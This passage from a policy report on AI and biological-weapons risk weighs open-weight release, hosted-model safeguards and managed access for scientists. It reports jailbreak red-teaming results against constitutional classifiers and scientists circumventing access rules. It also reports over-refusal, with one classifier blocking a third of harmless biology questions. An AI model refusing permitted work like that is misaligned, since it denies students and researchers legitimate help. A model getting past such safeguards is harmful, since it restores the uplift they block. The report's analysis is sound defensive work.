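Six of the seven studies were incomplete by this standard. Kapoor and colleagues said this didn't make the studies wrong, but meant they hadn't demonstrated an increased risk. That is a fair reading of the evidence but a poor rule for release. If a regulator waits for someone to complete all six steps, the developer will have published the weights long before. The method also can't weigh benefits against risks, as its designers acknowledge, or account for dangers nobody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk add up, which is the reason for keeping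 a fixed ceiling alongside the comparison.

### The US advice to monitor

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same approach when it advised the president on open weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, is greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and comes from future releases, beyond the risk from models that are already public.

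After reading 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to decide whether restrictions were warranted. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set beforehand, and restrict access to models if the risk became serious. It argued against restricting weights immediately because restrictions could slow safety research and push talent abroad, and other countries could release similar models anyway. It also noted that some commenters thought the US Constitution's protection of speech might cover publishing weights. Monitoring has drawbacks too, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do it well.

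NTIA stated that no model then available, open or closed, gave uplift on CBRN weapons compared with information on the internet. That was a reasonable summary in July 2024, but it is out of date. Zhang and colleagues have since found large gains for novices on computer-based problems, and RAND's tests suggest that open models are not far behind the best hosted ones. Hong and colleagues' trial found no clear benefit in the laboratory. The 2026 evidence therefore doesn't prove that open models have made an attack more likely, but it does remove the main factual support for NTIA's lack of alarm.

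For models about as capable as those people can already download, the advice against restrictions still holds. The evidence was too weak to justify restrictions in 2024, and restrictions now would come too late to have much effect. For models near the higher thresholds, NTIA's plan supports action, but it depended on thresholds agreed in advance, and the US still has no CBRN threshold in law that would stop an open release.

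NTIA also worried that evidence of danger might appear only after a model's release. This problem has become easier to manage because the strongest hosted models are usually a few months ahead of the downloadable ones. Government testers can examine hosted models to learn roughly what downloadable models will soon be able to do.

### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that publishing a model's weights adds 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of an event that kills a million people. The expected cost is

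1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 deaths a year

If the added chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is 1,000 deaths a year. Now suppose that openness saves 100 lives a year beyond what a hosted version of the same model would save, perhaps because more hospitals and laboratories can use it. The release breaks even when the added chance equals

100 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

An informed person today could defend a risk estimate of 1 in 100,000, at which publishing the weights is clearly right, or 1 in 1,000, at which it is clearly wrong.

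Experience can't narrow the range. By the formula given earlier for a run of failed attempts, ruling out an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without such an event. Trials are of limited help. In Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, models multiplied success on a typical laboratory task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If those multipliers applied to the whole attack, and the yearly chance without the model were 1 in 10,000 (also an invented figure), the model would add 40 expected deaths a year at the middle estimate and 162 at the upper one, but prevent 26 at the lower one. All three figures would be ten times as large if the starting chance were 1 in 1,000. The trial also compared having models with having none, whereas a release decision is about adding one model to those already public.

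The benefits are just as uncertain, since no study estimates how many lives open weights save. People also disagree about whether a million deaths at once are worse than a million spread over many years. Anyone who thinks they are worse should accept open weights only if the probability of a catastrophe is lower than the break-even figure.

If another developer will publish an equivalent model in four months, the release makes both the risk and the benefit start four months earlier. This shrinks the release's total risk and total benefit by the same proportion, so the break-even probability stays at 1 in 10,000.

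The example does support testing before release. A month's delay would mean saving about 8 fewer of the 100 lives that openness saves each year. A release that raises the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000 would cause a net loss of 900 expected lives a year, and the developer couldn't undo it. Testing can show whether the model can do anything dangerous that public models can't, though not how likely an attack is. If it can't, the added chance of an attack is close to zero and the release should go ahead.

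### The dispute of July 2026

The argument became a public dispute after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying US models through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Other press reports described a revived plan to ban Chinese models. All these reports described options, and their details varied.

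On 24 July, four days after the reports of a ban, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers control over their own data. They accept that nobody can recall released weights, but say that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, because those models can fail or fall into the wrong hands. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed.

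Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called instead for mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. He also wanted tighter limits on selling chips to China and action against large-scale distillation.

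Amodei is right about the ban, at least for CBRN risk, because the ban would leave the weights online for anyone who ignored it. Sanctions might discourage a Chinese company from publishing its next model, but they might also end the cooperation needed for a shared testing rule. Amodei thinks China could agree to such a rule because biological weapons threaten it too.

All the parties have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Microsoft rents out computing, and many of the smaller signatories build products on cheap open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI's president,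 Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports a claim that OpenAI is nevertheless lobbying against open weights, but gives no evidence for it.

Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the risk to protect itself from cheaper rivals. Anthropic opposed a ban that would have helped it, which counts against the accusation. But limits on chips and distillation would also hold back the Chinese companies that compete with it. A compulsory test could favour closed developers too, because they can point to filters and monitoring, while an open developer's model has to pass without them. This difference in treatment is justified if it reflects a real difference in risk. Because the test could favour some developers over others, a public body should set the pass mark rather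 than a competitor.

The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. The letter supports rigorous evaluation and red-teaming, and Amodei supports openness for models that pass. They differ on when to act. The signatories could accept most of his proposal if "demonstrated harms" includes dangerous test results, but if somebody must be hurt first, the standard is useless against a pandemic.

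### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

The letter's argument about defence covers only cybersecurity, where defenders can use a capable model to find weaknesses before attackers do. Amodei, by contrast, expects biology to favour attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case, as he says it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme.

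A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but developing and producing a vaccine is far slower. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the American public within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, and producing enough for the world took much longer.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to see what the difference means for release. In one of the policies he models, selected defenders get a model first and the public gets the weights later. The head start is useful only if the defenders finish their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If each of these waiting times has a constant chance of ending at any moment, the probability of success is

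P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, an average wait of just over a year. Take a head start of four months. If a repair takes a month on average, as it might for software, P is about 91%. If the defence takes two years on average, as a vaccine might, P is about 13%, and even that is generous, because the formula allows for some impossibly fast vaccines. The one-month and two-year figures are illustrative.

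So early access to a model's weights won't protect a population through vaccines, but it could still help the companies that screen DNA orders, whose defences are mostly software.

The attacker's side of Amodei's argument is much weaker on present evidence. Only about 5% of the novices with models finished Hong and colleagues' three core tasks, in a laboratory someone else had equipped. His phrases "quickly" and "widely available materials" don't describe what novices have managed so far, though they may describe a future model. Trained people could do better, but no published trial shows how much. Some defences, such as better ventilation, mask stockpiles and early detection, work against any pathogen and can be put in place before an attack.

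Commey's model also supports the best argument for releasing the weights, which is that closing a model mainly delays people who have no other way to get something similar. Under his baseline, after a year without a release, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of having found a substitute, and defenders outside the big institutions have a 50% chance. Publishing the weights at the start would raise the attackers' chance of having the capability by 39 points and the defenders' by 50. But unskilled opportunists, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute, would gain nearly the full capability. Commey finds that each of his four release policies is best under some assumptions, and that the results depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

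In biology, the defenders who most need a dangerous capability are vaccine developers, public health agencies and screening companies. There are few enough of them for a provider to check who they are and give them access to a hosted model. Software has millions of defenders, so the same arrangement would leave most of them out. The defensive case for publishing weights is therefore weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, even if attackers have no special advantage. This argument holds only if providers approve access quickly, because a health agency that waits three months during an outbreak would have been better off downloading the weights.

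### Open biological models and published methods

Specialised biological models need a separate judgement. NTIA pointed out that they could create new information, whereas chatbots mostly repeat what already exists. Its report otherwise covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, but it thought that sufficiently capable biological models deserved attention at any size. Evo 1, which generated most of the working phage genomes, falls below that threshold with 7 billion parameters.

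The benefits of openness are also larger here. A biologist usually has to adapt a model to a particular protein or organism, often with unpublished data, and that is much easier with the weights. Other laboratories can check a result by running the same model. Few academic groups can afford to host a model for outside users, so one with closed weights may become unavailable when the project ends. For structure predictors and most design tools, these reasons are enough to justify releasing the weights.

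The choice between openness and security remains unsettled for the few models that predict how a pandemic pathogen could become more dangerous. The people who could use such a prediction for harm already have laboratories, and Commey's calculations suggest asking how soon they could get an equivalent model elsewhere. Many of the best biological models are open from the start, so an equivalent may already be available, in which case withholding one more gains nothing. If the model depends on measurements that only one team has made, an equivalent may be several years away, and closing the model is worth far more than closing a chatbot.

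Publishing a model's method and publishing its weights are separate decisions, though developers often treat them as one. A paper can reveal much of what closed weights protect, as when GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt published biological tools in SecureBio's test. As agents improve, withholding a model's weights while publishing its full method and data will achieve less.

Secret methods would damage science more than closed weights would, though. Reviewers couldn't check the work, and other groups would repeat the same mistakes. Developers would say less if publishing a method brought them trouble, and that would also hurt an oversight office, because developers' published claims are one of the easiest ways to find out which models deserve attention.

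For the few dangerous models, the data is the best thing to withhold. A general description of the method lets other scientists judge the work and apply it to harmless organisms, but an attacker without the measurements would have to repeat years of laboratory work. Reviewers could reproduce the result inside the secure research environment that already holds the data. Details that matter only for making a pathogen more dangerous can stay there as well. A journal editor working alone can't reliably identify those details, so the developer should ask for a biosecurity review before submitting the paper, while its contents can still be changed.

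## Safeguards on hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can train it to decline dangerous requests. The provider can also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. It can monitor accounts for patterns across many conversations, ban those that break its rules and report them to the authorities. When someone finds a way past these safeguards, the provider can fix the flaw for every user at once.

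Developers usually switch on the strictest of these protections when a model reaches a capability threshold. In published tests, the best classifiers make it hard to get a full set of dangerous answers, which matters most for stopping novices. They are much less effective against a trained scientist with a plausible reason for asking, and the burden falls mostly on biologists with innocent questions.

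Refusal training is the weakest protection. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude with a sample of prompts that testers had written to get past safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without refusal training and about 14% against one with it. Adding a classifier that screens requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second that screens answers cut it to 0.5%.

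### How a constitutional classifier works

Anthropic calls these classifiers constitutional because it trains them from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. The chemical rules, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers to fit each rule. Other software translates and rewords them and adds versions that imitate known attacks. The developers then mix in harmless questions and fine-tune a language model to tell harmful text from harmless text.

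In the 2025 design, one classifier checks the request before the model answers. A second scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a limit. Lowering the limit stops more attacks but also cuts off more answers to harmless questions.

The method's main advantage is speed, because developers can respond to a new danger by rewriting the rules, generating fresh examples and retraining, without waiting to collect real cases. The list of permitted subjects is as important as the list of forbidden ones, because the classifier learns from it what to allow. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier from outside Anthropic that uses the same approach, and lists legitimate uses such as journalism, defensive analysis and support for victims.

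### What the tests found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten CBRN questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody submitted a method that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial provider to accept.

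The low costs that people quote from the same work belong to a later version, which those testers did not attack.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The new system evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it, and it works in two stages to save computation. The first stage checks all traffic using values the model has already calculated while writing, so it needs very little extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage only checks whether the subject is biology.

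| System | Human testing | Attacks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 prototype | More than 3,000 hours | None answered all ten questions | About 44% | – |
| 2025 later version | None aimed at it | Under 5% of automated attempts succeeded | 0.38 percentage points more with chemical rules; about 1.74% with CBRN rules | 23.7% on top of the model's own |
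| 2026 system | 1,736 hours | One answered more than five of eight questions; none answered all eight | 0.05% | 3.5% of the previous generation's |

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the progress. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the previous generation on real traffic, and it refused 0.073%. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third. The reduction in computing is much larger, and it matters because a provider is more likely to run a safeguard on every request if it takes little computing.

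It is less certain that the new system is stronger. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have expected about four, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

The choice of test questions also affects the result. In the 2025 trial, four submissions succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. An office assessing a claim about a classifier's strength should therefore ask which questions the testers used and whether a real attacker would need the answers.

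### Why most blocked requests are innocent

Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent people. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a provider receives 10 million biology requests a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of the legitimate requests and catches 95% of the malicious ones:

10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000 legitimate requests blocked

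10 × 0.95 = 9.5 malicious requests blocked

About 1 blocked request in 500 is malicious. Blocking a request is an easy precaution, but a block is very weak evidence against the sender. A provider that reported every block to the police would report about 500 innocent requests for each malicious one.

A second check could leave few enough requests for people to investigate properly. If reviewers could clear 99% of the false alarms while keeping 90% of the real ones, about 50 innocent requests and 8 or 9 malicious ones would remain, so roughly one in seven would be malicious.

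The false-alarm rate in this example is probably too low. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology. If 1 request in 100 were about biology and all the blocked requests were among them, the false-alarm rate for biology requests would be 5%. The provider would then block 500,000 legitimate biology requests a day, and only about 1 in 50,000 blocked requests would be malicious.

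### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons present a different problem because the people who know which questions are worrying often can't share that knowledge with a private company. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

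NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level the company could receive. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and tested it on artificial conversations, which avoided giving users' data to the government. NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier.

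Anthropic reported that, in preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. The tests used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones if the total was close to 300. By the formula given earlier for a run of failed attempts, zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. A rate that high would produce many false alarms in real traffic, where almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is innocent.

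The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on part of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Software that reviews several flagged conversations together then correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The most useful part of the project is how a government agency and a company worked together while keeping secrets from each other. An office could arrange the same exchange for radiological weapons, where Gupta and colleagues found material uplift and the government also holds some of the expertise.

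### Monitoring accounts

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a dangerous project if each request looks harmless by itself. Account monitoring can catch some of these projects, because investigators can examine weeks of requests together and look for links between accounts.

This depends on having records, and many business customers don't want a provider to keep their conversations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, offers eligible customers "zero data retention". That month, the company also described data retention as necessary for safe access to its models in advanced biology. Each position makes sense for different customers, but an office should ask whether anyone can use a model's strongest biological abilities without leaving a record.

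Bans are the usual response to misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received about 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, just over a tenth of those appealed. These figures cover bans for all reasons and don't list biology separately. The reversals were 0.4% of all bans, but this does not show that the other bans were right, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest user may switch to another company instead of appealing.

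### The September 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, gives the most detailed public account of this kind of monitoring. Along with many other kinds of misuse, it describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request in May for help with a grant application for a project to alter a virus in ways that could help it spread and escape immunity. A military research institute was due to host the work. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI developers and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days.

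In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was limited and mainly clerical.

In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how certain viruses evade immunity. The classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening the virus. The last two cases involved designing toxins computationally, largely for stated medical purposes, and the classifiers hardly interfered. Anthropic says it intended this, because it built the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons.

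Press coverage made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. The New York Times titled its article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that the company had "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". Gounder is right that the company acted voluntarily, but classifiers blocked all the original requests only in the first case, and Claude later gave editorial help to the same research effort.

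Much of the disclosure remains unverified. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and pathogens, and stated that it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm. This protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how dangerous the work was or how much Claude contributed. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told Science that many, if not all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology, according to Dnews' Greek report *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*.

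Anthropic's wider search partly supports him. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also said the five cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats. The cases are good evidence that trained scientists want Claude enough to break its access rules, but they only weakly suggest that anyone used it for a weapon. A government reviewer with access to the full records could check the company's account without exposing the scientists.

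The cases do show the limits of classifiers. A vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask the same question in the same words, so no filter can tell them apart from the request alone. Anthropic concludes that providers also need information about users and their institutions. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it is setting up an access programme for biologists, but the third, fourth and fifth cases support it.

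### The cost to legitimate biologists

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked a much wider range of biology requests than before. Anthropic expected this to block many innocent requests too, and accepted that because misuse could be catastrophic. A user whose request is blocked usually gets an answer from a less capable Claude model instead, and can see that the switch has happened.

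The classifier blocked many ordinary questions. In an informal test that June, seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), including 11 of 15 on virology and all 15 on high-school biology. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The test was small and nobody reviewed it, but blocking every high-school biology question is clearly a problem. An anonymous biologist complained in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that the restrictions also covered questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

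Park, writing for the trade site Forkast, reports that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier on 7 August, cutting the number of harmless biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. If the same reduction applied to seconds0's questions, the classifier would still block six or seven of the 120. Such a quick improvement suggests that much of the original blocking was avoidable, provided the new version still stops as many dangerous requests. Whenever a provider loosens a safeguard, an office should ask how much the change reduces the blocking of harmless requests and how many dangerous requests the safeguard still stops.

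Exemptions for verified scientists can spare researchers wrongful refusals, but a student with homework or a patient with a lab result will not apply for one, so the public version has to handle their questions well. Providers should report wrongful refusals separately for school biology, medicine and research, because a provider could block most biology questions and still report a tiny overall refusal rate if few of its users' questions are about biology.

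### How far to rely on these safeguards

People have found ways past refusals, classifiers and bans. Expert testers got past an earlier version of the 2026 classifier on most of the target questions, though this took substantial effort. An office should expect safeguards to increase the time and skill an attacker needs, but should not assume that a hosted model with good safeguards is harmless.

The added cost matters most to novices. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs reliable answers to nearly every question in a long project, because they can't tell which answers are wrong. Their simple model gives an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful tester. Over ten steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is

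0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

The real chance could be much higher. The calculation treats each step as independent, but a method that works on one question often works on the next, and an attacker who fails can try again. Bans and monitoring are useful partly because they limit the number of attempts.

Strict safeguards on one model also achieve less if an equally capable model has weak ones. The platform in Anthropic's first case moved its users' biology requests to a competitor's more permissive model. A minimum standard for all providers whose models reach the same capability threshold would therefore protect the public better than a very high standard at one company.

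Testers need to examine the complete service as well as the classifier. In the 2025 trial, one apparent success came from a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model. An office could require providers to record when they learned of each serious weakness, when they fixed it and whether anyone had exploited it in the meantime. Providers can determine whether a weakness was exploited only if they have kept the conversations.

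## Deciding who may use a capable model

A classifier can't determine a user's purpose from the request alone, so some providers use managed access, giving a model only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Biologists already accept similar checks on access to data. To use GISAID, a database of virus genomes, they register with an institutional email address and agree to its terms.

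Managed access is worthwhile for the few riskiest biological tools and for versions of leading chatbots that refuse fewer requests. It does little to stop misuse by a scientist with genuine credentials, and it cannot stop someone from running a model that is already public. Anyone who wants to build a new biological design usually has to order DNA, whichever model they used, so controls on models need to be combined with screening of DNA orders.

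### How managed access works

Carter and Butchello (2026) set out a procedure in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. The developer first assigns the tool one of four risk levels, which determines what a user has to prove.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the provider's servers |
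| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general protein or genome model that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | Identified users who also have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
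| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory results to validate it | Identified users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified users who also have a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, the checks for a hosted tool are one step lighter than those for a download, because the provider can see how people use a hosted tool and cut off their access. The lightest check is a registration form with a confirmed email address and an affiliation. If users must have a reason for access, they also have to show an identity document or take a call, and give some evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. If access is for a specific project, the provider looks at grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the user's plans.

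After approving someone, the provider logs what they do. Even a count of each user's requests can show unusual activity, and the provider can check heavy users further. If a flagged user has no good explanation, the provider can refuse the request or withdraw access. Approval should expire when the project ends or the user changes jobs, because the reasons for granting it may no longer apply.

Rating the tool is the hardest step. Carter and Butchello raise the level for tools that use new experimental data, produce designs unlike anything in nature, or work across many organisms. A general genome model such as Evo 1 resembles their level 2 example, so only identified users should have received its weights. Anyone could already download the model by the time the phage experiment confirmed in the laboratory that adapted versions could produce working designs, which is a reason to rate it higher.

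The framework draws on six case studies and interviews with 15 more people. It is good evidence of what developers and biosecurity experts consider workable, but it doesn't show how many malicious applicants the checks would stop. In February 2026 NTI said it would next define the risk levels more clearly and help develop a platform to demonstrate managed access. A working group of NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* already deals with biological design tools and could help governments agree on the levels.

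### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

The leading chatbot developers have built their own access programmes, partly because their ordinary safeguards hinder scientists. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's ordinary safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

OpenAI runs one programme for its mainline models and another for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application form for the mainline models, requires an organisation to prove its identity and describe research that fits its mission. It may then use the models only for the purposes OpenAI approves, such as vaccine development or public-health work. OpenAI also asks it to confirm that it has:

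- channels for reporting misconduct;
- basic controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access;
- a named person who oversees use of the programme.

The organisation must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund.

To use GPT-Rosalind, an organisation must also show that its research has a clear public benefit and keep the model in a secure, well-managed environment, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Rosalind refuses far fewer questions than the public model with the same weights, so the approval process partly replaces refusals as a safeguard against misuse.

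Anthropic moved later, and in August 2026 it was still limiting biologists and chemists to its Opus models, while its stronger Fable models blocked professional biology questions. It was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its most capable models, and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now lists the model as available to vetted life scientists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may limit, suspend or terminate the access of anyone it suspects of breaking the rules.

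The companies' programmes make it easier to revoke access than NTI's framework does, because approved users never hold the weights. Under the framework, some users receive a full model, and a licence forbids them to pass on tools at levels 3 and 4. The developer can sue a user who breaks the licence, but can't take back a copy. Carter and Butchello mention a better option for these tools, which is to let scientists work with the weights in a protected environment that prevents downloading. An office should make that the normal arrangement at level 4.

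NTI's framework is clearer about what applicants need to show. OpenAI's terms let the company take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion" and describe no appeal. A company should be able to cut off a suspicious account immediately, but a laboratory that loses access during an outbreak needs someone else to review the decision quickly, and a public office could do that.

### Whether academic developers can afford it

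Rivera objects to managed access because of the burden it would put on academic groups. Besides paying for servers, a group would have to build and maintain the software that lets outsiders use its tool, probably without extra money or staff. It would also have to decide which strangers to trust, and few biologists have any training in that.

Restrictions can also lead to wasted work, and Rivera gives the example of AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind initially kept the code private, even from the journal's reviewers, and limited users to ten submissions a day. Scientists protested in an open letter that nobody could evaluate the model properly. Other researchers had already spent time rebuilding its predecessor as an open tool, and the protesters expected the same duplication with AlphaFold 3.

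Carter and Butchello reply that publishing a model doesn't make it usable by everyone. Many biologists have neither the computers nor the programming skill to run one, so a hosted version with a simple interface can reach more people. Some hosted services also let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. These answers work better for ordinary users than for researchers who want to study or rebuild the model itself.

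Shared hosting would relieve developers of much of the cost. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for new platforms where necessary. Rivera similarly proposes that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories could host high-risk models for groups that can't host them themselves. Staff at national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had the computers, legal support and procedures for checking users.

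Universities could take over some of the vetting. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier system modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering checks on customers, with research institutions vouching for their own scientists. Rivera describes a working example from medical data, the US *All of Us* programme. A scientist's institution accepts responsibility by contract, and once the scientist has completed training and passed an exam, they don't need to apply again for each project. A similar system for biology would save work, but providers should still be able to ask about the purpose of a high-risk project.

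Limiting the scheme to a few tools makes it affordable. One public platform could plausibly host the 13 tools that RAND's index rated as high concern. But eight of them were already fully open, so restricting access now could make a difference for at most five, plus future versions and new tools. The best time to arrange hosting is therefore when a funder approves a project, so the developer can budget for it.

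Even with funding, academics would face pressure to release their tools openly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that universities reward open release when they decide on promotion and tenure. Most journals and many funders also require open data and tools, and several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees had to negotiate exceptions. Journals and universities would need to count a tool on a managed platform as properly published.

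Rivera expects riskier tools to appear in the near to medium term. Building a platform takes time, so it would be a mistake to wait for those tools to appear before starting.

Britain has already found up to £300 million for its AI Biosecurity Lab, which is more than a hosting platform is likely to need. If the lab gives outside scientists access to restricted models, the government should set the conditions and choose the users, because OpenAI and Anthropic will supply both money and models.

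### Who gets left out

Legitimacy checks tend to favour scientists at famous institutions. A researcher at a new institute in a poorer country may have few publications, and a reviewer in California may not know the institute. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person rather than an automated system to decide. Human review costs more and takes longer, so an office should set a deadline for decisions. It should also require the provider to give reasons for a refusal.

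Providers also choose where to launch. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified American businesses in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Starting with a small group made sense while OpenAI was testing its checks, but laboratories outside the United States had to wait almost five months for access.

Nationality is a poor criterion for access. Anthropic shut everyone out of two models after the June 2026 export order because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A vetted programme could ask for passports in advance, but a provider can learn little about a scientist's work from their citizenship. It has more evidence for deciding on access when an institution takes responsibility for its staff.

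Some foreign scientists would not trust a platform run by the US government. One interviewee added that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves if they fear their research interests could cost them funding or expose them to intimidation. An international host may do better. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is building a platform with risk-based access for researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world.

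Discounts help some users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI covers access costs for vetted developers working on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide, but biologists still couldn't use its strongest models for their work, so approval mattered more to them than price.

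### Insiders and stolen accounts

A scientist with a real post and grant will pass every check in NTI's framework, whatever they intend. Purpose checks still produce a description of the work that a reviewer can later compare with the logs. If a user approved for work on a plant disease starts asking about human immunity, the provider has a reason to question them. An insider whose approved project closely resembles the harmful one is much harder to notice.

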